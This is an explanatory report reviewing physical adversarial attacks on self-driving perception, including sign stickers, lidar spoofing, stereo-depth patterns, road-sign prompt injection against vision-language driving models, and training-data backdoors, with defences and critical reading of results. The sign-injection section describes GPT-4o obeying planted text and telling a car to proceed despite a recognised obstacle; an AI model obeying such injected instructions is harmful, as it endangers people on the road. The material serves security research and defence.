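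A car may still respond to a pedestrian that its detector misses. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which attacks that caused misdetection more than 70% of the time could still leave the behaviour of a complete driving system unchanged. One reason is tracking, which keeps an object in the car's list for a while after the detector loses it. Suppose the tracker drops an object after ten misses in a row. If the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 70%, the chance that it misses any given ten in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In reality, the attacker's chances are higher because the patch looks much the same from one frame to the next, so misses tend to come in runs.

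Some attackers use light, which leaves nothing on the sign afterwards. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and the model classified it as 80 km/h. Other researchers made patches that affect recognition only when headlights shine on them at night, so a person walking past by day is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

**Adversarial training** is the most direct defence against altered signs and patches. During training, engineers repeatedly generate the change that hurts the current model most and then teach the model the correct answer for the altered image. In the notation used earlier, they look for the model parameters θ that minimise

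average over images of [ the largest L(f(x + d), y) for any allowed d ],

where L now measures the error against the correct output y. The weakness lies in the word "allowed". A model that has trained against faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a bright sticker, a shadow or reflected sunlight. Engineers can add those as well, but each addition makes training slower and may reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and they have to think of the change before an attacker does.

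### Lane markings and maps

Lane detection matters particularly for driver assistance, where one model's output can directly steer the car. In 2021 Sato and colleagues designed road patches that look like dirt but made the lane model detect a lane bending left, so the car steered left. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, the car could leave its lane before the driver could react, which weakens the usual argument that a supervising driver would correct the error.

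*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) examines what happens after such an error, whether the patch is on the road or on the back of the car ahead. Only some patches cause mispredictions that lead to unsafe driving, so the experimenters inserted errors directly into the network's output, using error sizes from earlier attacks. This is a sensible way to test the safeguards around a model, but it can't show how often a real patch would produce those errors.

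Newer cars may also draw a map as they drive, using a model that turns camera images into lane boundaries and crossings. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims the first physical attack on such models, made with inconspicuous changes at the roadside. It also points out that some older lane attacks rely on shadows, so they need the right weather and time of day.

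*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) used an image generator to find faint road patterns that disturb a mapping model. The researchers copied the patterns by hand in chalk on a real road and filmed them with the same camera rig. The model drew a nonexistent pedestrian crossing around the vehicle and a nonexistent piece of road boundary on the right. The researchers call this a proof of concept and give no success rate, but the effect of a rough chalk copy suggests that the attack doesn't depend on precise printing. A stored map, like the one Waymo uses, could provide a separate record to check the false crossing against.

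### Lidar and the limits of sensor fusion

Lidar doesn't read colours the way a camera does, so a printed sticker does little against it. Attackers instead change the shape of objects or the echoes that return to the sensor. Gupta and Passerone describe 3D-printed polyhedrons that lidar models mistook for vehicles. They also report an experiment by Liu and Hu under harder conditions for the attacker, who sees only the model's final output. A single object design misled seven models across three datasets and withstood common defences.

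**Sensor fusion** should help, because an object that looks like a car in the lidar data may look like a box in the camera image. The frustum attack by Hallyburton and colleagues can get round this check. A camera measures an object's direction well but its distance badly. Everything in the pyramid-shaped region from the lens through the object's outline appears in the same part of the image. If an attacker adds false lidar points inside that region, in front of a real car or behind it, the camera still detects a car in that direction and seems to confirm the false distance. The researchers tested the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine camera and lidar.

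Other attacks mislead two sensors at once. In 2021, Cao and colleagues demonstrated physical objects designed to mislead camera and lidar together. Gupta and Passerone show a patch that hides pedestrians from both ordinary and infrared cameras. Sensor fusion makes attacks harder because one object has to meet several conditions, but agreement between two sensors is weak evidence that they are right if the same object can influence both.

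In ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International's report on research into such attacks, the researcher Pajic suggests adding stereo cameras, which can estimate distance and so help the car detect false lidar points. Hallyburton calls them the more reliable check in the same report, but adds that nobody has yet validated software well enough to decide whether the cameras and lidar agree, or what the car should do if they don't. Choosing a response is especially difficult because an attacker could easily stop a car that brakes at every disagreement, but ignoring disagreements would make the check useless.

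Engineers can also compare successive scans, since a real car moves smoothly while injected points may appear suddenly or jump about. Such time-based checks have existed for lidar since at least 2021. A later attack, *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), injects false points that change over time instead of a fixed shape. Attackers can also use mirrors, which alter the echoes without any electronics. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence against mirror attacks.

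### Depth from cameras

Stereo cameras have a weakness of their own. A stereo system finds the same point in the left and right images and measures how far it has shifted between them:

distance = focal length × spacing between cameras / shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.3 metres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 30 pixels between the two images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels in the image, each stripe matches several stripes in the other image equally well. If the software picks a match one stripe too far along, it measures a shift of 40 pixels and the car appears to be 7.5 metres away. An error of one stripe in the other direction gives a shift of 20 pixels and an apparent distance of 15 metres.

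A team led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida, with two Japanese universities, tested several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models for this weakness. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that all of them had it. In one experiment, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An automated vehicle's perception system judged part of the patterned vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern can be enough, and ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

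The team's defences address the matching step. For conventional algorithms, a software change recognises repeated patterns and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. The researchers also modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested the defences in simulation and with a real vehicle at a closed test site, which puts the work at about level III on the concreteness scale. The September announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences. The team was due to present the study at a security conference in November.

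Conventional algorithms fail in the same way on a plain stripe pattern, so the pattern does not mainly exploit learning under the test set out earlier. Attackers can also tune a pattern to a trained network. In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture misled depth models in digital images but worked poorly when printed. When they optimised the pattern's spacing together with its texture, the printed version also worked. It misled two current stereo models and Intel RealSense depth cameras, which are commercial products but not car sensors.

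*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) used a test setup closer in geometry to a car. A small ground vehicle with cameras 1.8 metres high and 0.3 metres apart drove towards the patches until it was 2 metres away. The vehicle had no lidar to measure the true distance, so the researchers used an estimate as their reference, which makes the exact size of the errors less certain.

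A pattern covering a whole car can hide it by making its estimated depth blend into the background. Zhao and colleagues found that a pattern made for one stereo model also worked on others. They then tried it in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, where the automated car slowed down and changed lanes for an ordinary car ahead. Radar would be a useful check on such attacks because it measures distance without matching patterns between images.

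### Prediction, planning and end-to-end driving

The models that rely on perception don't process the roadside object directly, but an attacker can mislead them by causing perception errors. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) does this with a fixed pattern on a car. As the automated car drives past, its view of the pattern changes and its estimate of the other car's position drifts. In the paper's detailed example, the error grew from 0.31 to 0.63 and then 0.91 metres. The prediction model treated this drift as real movement and forecast that the other car would cross into the automated car's path. The predicted path was off by 2.82 metres, and the automated car braked hard.

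This attack is a problem for the time-based checks described above, which look for objects that jump, because its false movement is smooth and physically plausible. The researchers warn that it may be more or less effective with other models, sensors, fusion methods and planners. One detailed example also can't show how often the attack would make cars brake.

An attacker can also drive badly on purpose, without altering any surface. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, in a closed loop with aggressive cars around them. Both models had scored above 0.8 out of 1 for driving quality and route completion in steady traffic, but they did markedly worse among the aggressive cars, and in one example both collided. The car's sensors reported the scene correctly, so these weren't adversarial examples in the strict sense. Human drivers would find such traffic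 difficult too.

*Off the Rails* (2026) reports one of the more useful experiments on attacking the images that end-to-end models receive, because it includes a control. The researchers attacked models that produce many possible paths and score them to choose the best. They optimised a single patch for many scenes and tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. In a representative recording, the patch mainly caused frontal collisions and never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane.

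The success rates are hard to interpret because random patches, used as a control, also "succeeded" in 45% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, yet changed the average driving score by no more than half a percentage point. The measure presumably counts any fall in the score, however small, and chance alone would produce one about half the time. Collision rates are more informative, and with random patches they ranged from about 2% to 9%. With patches aimed at the model GTRS-Dense, they stayed at or below 3.7%, so the physical attack barely affected that model. Its performance fell substantially when attackers could edit the whole image, so the researchers attribute the low collision rate to the limits of a single patch rather than to the model's robustness.

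Attacks that alter the whole image are usually the strongest and the hardest to carry out on a road. *UniAda* (2026), a white-box attack, adds the same barely visible pattern to every frame to shift both steering and acceleration at once. On three end-to-end systems, it increased the steering error by 2.9 to 8.6 degrees more than the closest earlier method. An attacker who could alter every frame inside a real car would already have broken into its electronics, and could perhaps forge the steering command instead.

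*AD²* (2026) studies three less direct ways of changing the image in closed-loop driving, all of them black-box attacks. Sound can shake a camera enough to blur its picture, electromagnetic interference can distort the signal on its way from the sensor, and ghost objects can be added digitally. The paper also proposes a separate detector for signs of an attack. As with lidar disagreements, the difficulty is choosing a safe response to an alarm. If a false alarm stops the car, an attacker can stop it by causing false alarms.

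### When the model reads the sign

A conventional sign recogniser chooses from a fixed list of signs. If somebody holds up a poster with a sentence on it, the sentence has no entry in the list and the recogniser can't obey it. A vision-language model has no such limit. One part of it converts the camera image into the internal form that the language model works with, another part does the same for the developer's instructions, and the language model continues from both together:

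output = language model(encoded image, encoded instructions)

Words on a sign therefore reach the language model alongside the developer's question, which makes prompt injection possible from outside the car. The problem is harder in driving than in many other uses because a car is supposed to follow some written instructions from strangers, such as a temporary diversion sign or a worker's stop board.

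Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested how far this could be taken by an attacker who can place a sign where the vehicle will see it but can't touch the vehicle or its software. The attack is black-box, except that the attacker knows the standing instructions the developer gave the model. The researchers justify this assumption by pointing out that such information often appears in documentation or is leaked.

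The driving task used DriveLM, a research system in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera images, three facing forward and three facing back, and then chooses an action such as braking or turning. The researchers used street photographs from the public nuScenes dataset, choosing scenes where a wrong action could cause a collision. They ran DriveLM with two general-purpose models that had no special training for driving, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 with 8 billion parameters.

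The search for a sign has two stages. In the first, another language model generates short phrases. The program places each phrase in several training images in plain, high-contrast colours and prompts the target model for what the car should do. It then returns the result to the language model, which uses it to generate the next phrase. This stage produces a list of ten candidate phrases.

The second stage chooses the phrase and its appearance together. For driving, the program varied the phrase, the letter colour and the background colour. It tried random combinations, kept those that worked on the most images, and drew the next batch mostly from similar combinations. This technique, called the cross-entropy method, needs only the model's answers. The attacker doesn't know exactly which picture the car will take, so the program optimises over several images at once, just as sticker attacks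 average over several views.

The signs made GPT-4o give the attacker's chosen action 81.8% of the time on the photographs used in the search. The rate was almost the same on photographs not used in the search, so the attack does not depend on particular images.

The researchers also printed signs for a small robotic car with a front camera and placed a second robot in its way. The correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the car to drive on. The tests took place in the hallways of a university building, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026). The researchers varied the lighting and the positions of the second robot and the sign, which was either on that robot or beside the route.

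| Share of answers matching the attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robotic car, sign on the robot ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Comparing the two models requires the columns without a sign. InternVL gave the attacker's answer for a third of the new street photographs even without an attack, so the sign added only about 18 percentage points. The reported spread around both figures is about 15 points, so even that increase is uncertain. GPT-4o rarely made the mistake without the sign and nearly always made it with it. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better reading. If they are right, models that read text better are also easier to redirect, at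 least until their developers train them to recognize which text to disregard.

GPT-4o's explanations support this. In one hallway test, it recognised the robot ahead and wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Better object detection would not have helped, since the model had already recognised the danger.

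The researchers removed each stage in turn to find out which matters more, counting only cases where the attacker wanted the car to proceed. GPT-4o followed the sign 84% of the time with both stages, 66% with the full list of phrases but plain colours, and 58% with a randomly chosen phrase in optimised colours. Wording therefore mattered somewhat more than appearance. According to UC Santa Cruz, the team doesn't fully understand why appearance makes a difference. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual examples, which could make an attack less obvious to bystanders.

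The street-photograph results are at level II on the concreteness scale and the hallway tests are arguably at level III. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist the attack better, or may read signs even better and so be more vulnerable. A more important difference is that DriveLM turns the model's answer into the car's next action, whereas a production car could have a separate check, like Waymo's validation layer, that rejects a command to drive into a detected pedestrian regardless of the sign. The attack is more worrying when the language model controls the car directly, or when the command is physically safe but wrong, such as an unnecessary stop or turn.

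Adversarial training is an obvious defense, but Burbano and colleagues left it for future work. They suggest filters that detect instructions in the image or in the model's output, and further training that discourages the model from obeying them. Removing all text from the image would also remove the legitimate signs that the car needs. Authentication works for a home speaker that takes orders only from its household, but it isn't practical to require a cryptographic signature from every road worker. The researchers conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to the vehicle's situation and purpose. To do that, the system has to treat a sign as a claim about the road and check it against everything else it can see. GPT-4o failed to do this with the robot directly in front of it.

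## Tests on production cars and complete driving systems

An attack succeeds at component level when one model gives a wrong output, for example when a detector misses a stop sign in 70% of video frames. It succeeds at system level when the car behaves wrongly, for example by driving past the stop line. A tracker, a planner, the brakes and often a driver come between the detector's output and the car's behavior, so the car may still stop even if the detector misses the sign.

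### Demonstrations in 2019 and 2020

In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent's Keen Security Lab put a few small stickers on the road in front of a Tesla Model S. The car's driver assistance system, Autopilot, mistook the stickers for a lane marking and steered towards the oncoming lane. Tesla replied that a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or the brakes.

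In February 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign. A 2016 Tesla with a Mobileye camera read the sign as 85 mph, and its cruise control began to accelerate the car. The finding was already dated, because Tesla no longer fitted Mobileye cameras to new cars. A newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly in McAfee's limited tests.

In a study published later in 2020, Nassi and colleagues projected images of people onto the road and inserted traffic signs into the video on roadside billboards. Neither method left anything on the road. Images that appeared for less than half a second affected a Tesla and a Mobileye unit, so a driver could easily miss the cause. Gupta and Passerone list emergency braking and speeding as possible results of such phantom images. As a defense, Nassi and colleagues proposed extra neural networks that check whether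 an object has plausible depth, lighting, surface and surroundings.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a production car's sign reader in real driving conditions. People are less likely to notice these alterations than the McAfee tape, which was easy to see. The attackers didn't know the internals of the sign reader's model.

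These results are hard to apply to current cars. An attack tuned to Tesla's old lane detector may have no effect on its current end-to-end network. Each demonstration also involved only one or two systems, which is enough to show that an attack is possible but not to estimate how many other cars it would work on.

### Stop signs in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how three well-known sign attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, affect a complete driving system. They printed full-size stop signs with the attack patterns and filmed them along a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4. For each stretch of about 5 metres, they recorded how often a detector found the sign. They then fed stop-sign detections at those rates to a simulated car with a standard tracker, the planner from Baidu's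 Apollo, and conventional steering and speed controllers.

The most effective attack hid the sign in 71.2% of frames on average. But at the usual speeds of 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car cross the stop line in cases where it stopped for an unaltered sign.

The 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It averages nine stretches of road, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector, YOLOv2, never found the altered sign or the original, yet those five count as complete successes for the attack. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the original.

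Another attack, on the newer YOLOv3, hid the sign at long range. But at 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, and between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker was therefore tracking the sign in time for the car to brake.

The researchers then redesigned the attacks for a moving car. Earlier attackers had given every apparent size of the sign equal weight when they optimised a pattern. The apparent size is

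s = focal length × real size / distance

so at constant speed the number of frames at size s falls in proportion to 1/s². A car sees far more small images of a sign than large ones. The redesigned attacks weighted the sizes accordingly and left out distances at which it is too late to brake.

| Attack and detector | Frames missed, original | Frames missed, redesigned | Runs past the stop line, original | Runs past the stop line, redesigned |
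|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 87.8% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 70.4% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 62.3% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

With the redesign, the average rate of violations rose by about 70 percentage points, although the share of missed frames rose by only about 20 points. Speed helps the attacker because a faster car has to detect the sign from farther away, where the patterns work better. Each rate comes from only ten runs, and the 10% rate required a further adjustment to the pattern.

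The original attacks also succeeded in some settings. With braking limited to 3.4 m/s², gentler than an emergency stop, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. An existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians led to collisions in about 47% of runs before the redesign and 82% afterwards. Component-level attacks therefore can't be assumed to fail in complete systems. Whether they succeed depends on the distance at which the model fails and how much room the car needs to respond.

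### Ten misses in a row

A tracker adds an object to its list after several detections in a row and deletes it after several misses in a row. Apollo's settings require four detections and six misses, Autoware's require three and five, and one research design requires 40 misses before deletion.

The tracker in the earlier pedestrian example drops an object after ten misses. An attack with an independent 80% chance of fooling each frame has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of fooling any given ten frames in a row.

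At 20 frames per second, however, ten frames last only half a second. The car receives 40 frames in two seconds, and the chance that they include at least ten misses in a row is about 62%. The tracker may also never add the sign to its list. If it needs four detections in a row, the chance of getting them in any particular four frames is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

In practice, misses tend to come in runs. Suppose the attack still fools 80% of frames overall, but after one miss the chance of another is 95%. The chance of missing ten particular frames in a row becomes

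0.8 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 0.50,

almost five times the earlier estimate. In an extreme case, the pattern might work in every frame on eight drives out of ten and in no frame on the other two, say because of the sun's position. The chance of ten misses would then be 80%.

Correlated misses can also help the car. A pattern that always fools the detector in the first four-fifths of the approach and never in the last fifth also succeeds in 80% of frames. The tracker then loses the sign at a distance but picks it up close by, and the attack fails if the car can still brake in time. An average success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a useful test has to report misses by distance and by run.

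Wang, Luo and colleagues measured success by distance, but their simulation dropped frames independently within each stretch. It therefore left out the longer runs of misses that a patch in steady light would cause, so their finding of no violations may be too favourable to the car.

End-to-end models may not have a separate tracker to smooth out brief errors. In *AD²*'s driving simulations, disturbing only some of the frames made these models drive significantly worse. *AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller when a detector flags such an attack, but it doesn't test this response, and its attackers didn't know about the detector.

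### Four production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran a much broader test than the early demonstrations, trying to hide signs from four recent car models. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they disclose only that the four were among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and the fourth read both.

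The researchers rebuilt RP2, SIB and FTE because nobody had released the original code. They prepared each attack on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and hoped it would transfer to the cars. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car at 5 mph past the printed signs on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

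| Attack | Success on other models, original papers | Runs fooled, stop sign on one car | Runs fooled, all other cars and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The six successful runs came from two combinations of attack and public detector, each of which worked all three times. The other 28 combinations never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. High transfer between research models didn't predict success on cars. FTE had the highest published rate, and its inventors had reported fooling a production car, but it fooled none of these four cars.

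The vulnerable car is still a concern, because two attacks prepared without any knowledge of its software hid a stop sign from it every time. The same attacks were less reliable in published tests on research models. The researchers suspect that the manufacturer may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms or used an older design, but they couldn't inspect the detector to check. They reported the problem to the manufacturer.

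The failures are not conclusive, because an attack that fails in all three attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence level. More runs would have taken so long that the lighting would have changed. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, but the estimate counts all sales of the five brands, and they tested at most one model from each.

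A missing dashboard symbol is also a mild system-level effect. The driver can still read the sign unless the attack has made it unreadable to people too, and most of these cars don't brake for it automatically. The experiment took place under safe conditions, which puts it at level III on the concreteness scale.

### How a car remembers a sign

Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they had passed its location. The researchers showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took it away, waited for up to a minute and drove past the empty spot. The car still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker would have dropped it after about three seconds.

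With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed every time the car could read it. An attacker who wants the car to see a false sign needs to succeed only once. Suppose the car gets m chances to read a sign and the attack works with probability p at each. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With five chances and p at 50%, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied this reasoning to measurements on research models. On models it wasn't made for, SIB hid signs 12.4% of the time and made false ones appear 64.2% of the time. The team didn't try false signs on the production cars, so the prediction still needs to be tested there.

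The early demonstrations fit this pattern fairly well, since the Keen Lab stickers and the projected figures both added something false. The McAfee sign differs because the car detected a real sign but misread the number. If the reading changes as the car approaches, the outcome depends on whether the software keeps the earlier value or replaces it.

Sign memory can't fully explain why so few attacks worked on the production cars. The attackers fooled only one car, which had a sign memory, and the only car without one resisted all six combinations they tried on it. Differences between the carmakers' models and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

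The formula also points to a weakness in the test itself. The number of chances is

m = detection distance / (speed × time needed to read the sign)

If a car can detect a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to read it, it gets about 13 chances to read it at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. An attack that blocks each attempt 80% of the time would hide the sign for the whole approach about 5% of the time at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. The rooftop speed limit kept people safe, but it may have made the cars look more robust than they are in traffic.

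### Films and mirrors in 2026

A team at the Technical University of Munich won the best paper award at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, in August 2026 for an attack on vehicle sensors. According to USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the researchers covered cameras and lidars with a film that bends light by a fixed angle. This shifts each sensor's view slightly away from the direction the software is set up for. The team tested the attack in simulation, in a laboratory and on a research vehicle.

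A shift of 20° seriously disturbed camera-based lane detection and lidar-based estimates of the car's own motion, and could send a car into the opposite lane. At that angle, an object 20 metres ahead appears about 7 metres to one side, or roughly two lanes away. The film barely lowered the object detector's confidence, so a safeguard that only looks for uncertain detections would probably miss the attack. The team suggests looking for physical traces of the film in the sensor data and checking whether the scene makes sense.

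The attacker has to touch the car to apply the film, which makes this attack less convenient than putting a sticker on a sign. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the sensors are easy to reach from outside and that owners rarely inspect them. The attack does not mainly exploit machine learning, since a hand-written program would also place objects in the wrong direction.

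Mirrors have a similar effect without contact. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) proposed them as a cheap way to mislead lidar. At the same conference, the team presented tests on a complete vehicle running Autoware. A mirror can reflect the laser so that an obstacle seems to appear in free space, or deflect it so that a real obstacle goes undetected. Even a 0.18-square-metre mirror costing less than $60 could create a false object that the software classified as a vehicle with high confidence. The researchers traced the error from the lidar data through planning and control to emergency braking.

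Neither team used a production car. Another group at the conference attacked one, a 2023 Hyundai, by sending messages on its internal network. The messages caused engine stalls but did not mislead any model. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, also finds little real-world testing.

Official vehicle tests don't make up for this. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that these tests commonly use standard dummies of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and that a manufacturer could tune a system to the dummies that still fails on people dressed differently. But EU rules allow authorities to retest cars already on the market under a wider range of conditions, which could in principle include altered signs.

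### Does evasion matter more for automated driving?

These attacks probably matter more for automated cars because no driver supervises them. In the simulations by Wang, Luo and colleagues, nothing stopped the car once the tracker had lost the sign, and the redesigned attacks made it cross the stop line in most runs. In the production cars, hiding a sign only removed a symbol from the display, and the driver could still see the road. A robotaxi company also runs the same software in every car, so an object that stops one car may stop others that pass it.

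A supervising driver can prevent an accident only if the error develops slowly enough for the driver to notice it and respond. The table below assumes that this takes 1.5 seconds. This figure and the other values are illustrative.

| Error | What the car does | Situation after 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read too high | Accelerates at 1 m/s² | About 5 km/h faster |
| Phantom obstacle | Brakes at 6 m/s² | About 32 km/h slower |
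| False lane marking | Drifts sideways at 1 m/s | 1.5 metres off centre |

If the car misreads a speed sign, the driver can easily correct the speed. In phantom braking, the car behind may already be too close by the time the driver reacts, 1.5 seconds later. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side. Drifting sideways at 1 metre per second, it would cross the line after 0.9 seconds, before the driver has turned the wheel. This agrees with the earlier road-patch experiments by Sato and colleagues. Tesla's answer to Keen Lab, that the driver can always take over, is therefore much more convincing for speed signs than for lane markings. It also depends on the driver watching the road, and a driver who trusts the system may need longer than 1.5 seconds to react.

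Automated cars have technical safeguards that many driver-assistance systems lack. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, say that most production systems for automated driving combine several sensors. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked documents for 13 car brands and found that, for 12 of them, the documents mention only a camera for sign recognition. Combining sensors helps against simple attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that false lidar points are easier to filter out when they are placed without regard to the camera image, because the two sensors then disagree.

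A better-prepared attacker can make the sensors agree, as in the frustum attack. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that three specialised defences failed to detect that attack. *SoK* adds a simulation that combines infrared light with false lidar points, and says that attackers can exploit sensor redundancy. These results show that extra sensors make attacks harder, but a laboratory software platform lacks some of the checks in a commercial robotaxi, such as Waymo's validation layer and detailed map.

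The production-car demonstrations described here all involved driver assistance, partly because researchers can rent such a car for a day, whereas companies control access to their robotaxis. There are also far more cars with driver assistance than robotaxis, which gives a roadside attacker many more targets. The lack of comparable public tests on robotaxis does not prove that they resist these attacks.

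A successful evasion attack is probably more serious in an automated car, but camera-based driver assistance is easier to attack successfully. Automated driving is the greater concern when an attack hides a stop sign or creates a false speed limit, because an attentive driver using driver assistance can correct the error. The argument is much weaker for attacks that affect lane keeping or cause sudden braking, because the driver may have less than two seconds to act and the car may have no second kind of sensor to check against.

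## Experiments that tamper with training

An attacker who can interfere with a model's training can create a weakness and choose the object that triggers it, whereas one who alters a road sign can only exploit weaknesses the finished model already has. In the experiments below, researchers poisoned their own models, so the results show what tampering can do once an attacker has access to training, but not how often attackers get that access.

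### Ways into a driving model

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) distinguishes poisoning by attackers with partial control of training, who can add or relabel a few examples, from poisoning by attackers with full control, who run the training or edit the weights.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | A way to contribute images or labels | Some images and labels |
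| Labelling contractor | A job there, or a break-in | Labels, and perhaps images, in the contractor's share |
| Pretrained model | A way to publish or replace a model that the carmaker builds on | The whole model, before the carmaker's own training |
| Fleet recordings | A place to stage scenes that cars will record | Images, and labels only indirectly |
| Federated learning | Control of the software in many cars | Updates to the model |
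| Over-the-air update | The update server and the key that signs updates | The whole finished model |

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* that developers commonly pay outside firms to label their recordings. A dishonest employee at such a firm could change labels without seeing the model. Islam and Zulkernine (2025) warn more generally in *Privacy-preserving Machine Learning in Internet of Vehicle Applications* that every outside service that collects data, trains models or deploys them adds a place where a breach can start.

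Pretrained models give an attacker more control. *VillainNet* (Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues, 2025) studied adaptable networks. Training these often takes more than a thousand hours of processor time, so organisations share finished ones. The paper also lists insiders and malware on training servers as routes for attack.

An attacker may be able to tamper with fleet recordings without breaking into any system. In the stop-sign scenario by Dede and colleagues, staged signs got into the training data through the carmaker's own process for correcting errors. However, the attacker has to wait for the next round of training and depends on reviewers labeling the scenes as intended.

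In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the parameters, which a server averages into the next version. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that attackers who take over a large part of a fleet could make false data look true, because the cars they control would agree with one another. They didn't test this. Oygenblik and colleagues also think attackers could use this route against the networks they studied, but know of no documented case.

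An attacker who swaps the model during an over-the-air update needs the carmaker's signing key, so that attack is mostly an ordinary computer break-in. But if the carmaker unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs it, every car will accept the update because the signature is genuine.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Poisoning that makes a model worse in general is fairly easy to notice. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) tested several kinds of poisoning on software that designs neural networks automatically, a task unrelated to driving. Subtle changes that left the labels correct had no significant effect, but random wrong labels on 5% to 10% of the training data made the resulting networks less accurate, on average, than networks picked at random. A carmaker that tests each model on clean data should catch a drop like that.

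A backdoor barely affects that test. As a baseline for their own attack, Oygenblik and colleagues took a sign classifier, put a small square on 10% of the training images, labelled all of those as one chosen sign and trained the model further. The table applies their average rates to 10,000 test images:

| Model | Correct on ordinary images | Attacker's sign reported on images with the square |
|---|---|---|
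| Unpoisoned | 9,600 | 334 |
| Backdoored | 9,550 | 9,970 |

The tester sees accuracy fall from 96.0% to 95.5%, which could easily pass for normal variation between training runs. When the square appears, accuracy falls to about 0.3%. If a share q of the test images happens to contain the trigger, the overall score is

(1 − q) × 95.5% + q × 0.3%

With five such images among the 10,000, q is 0.0005 and the score is 95.45%. The tester would have to look at those five images separately to notice anything.

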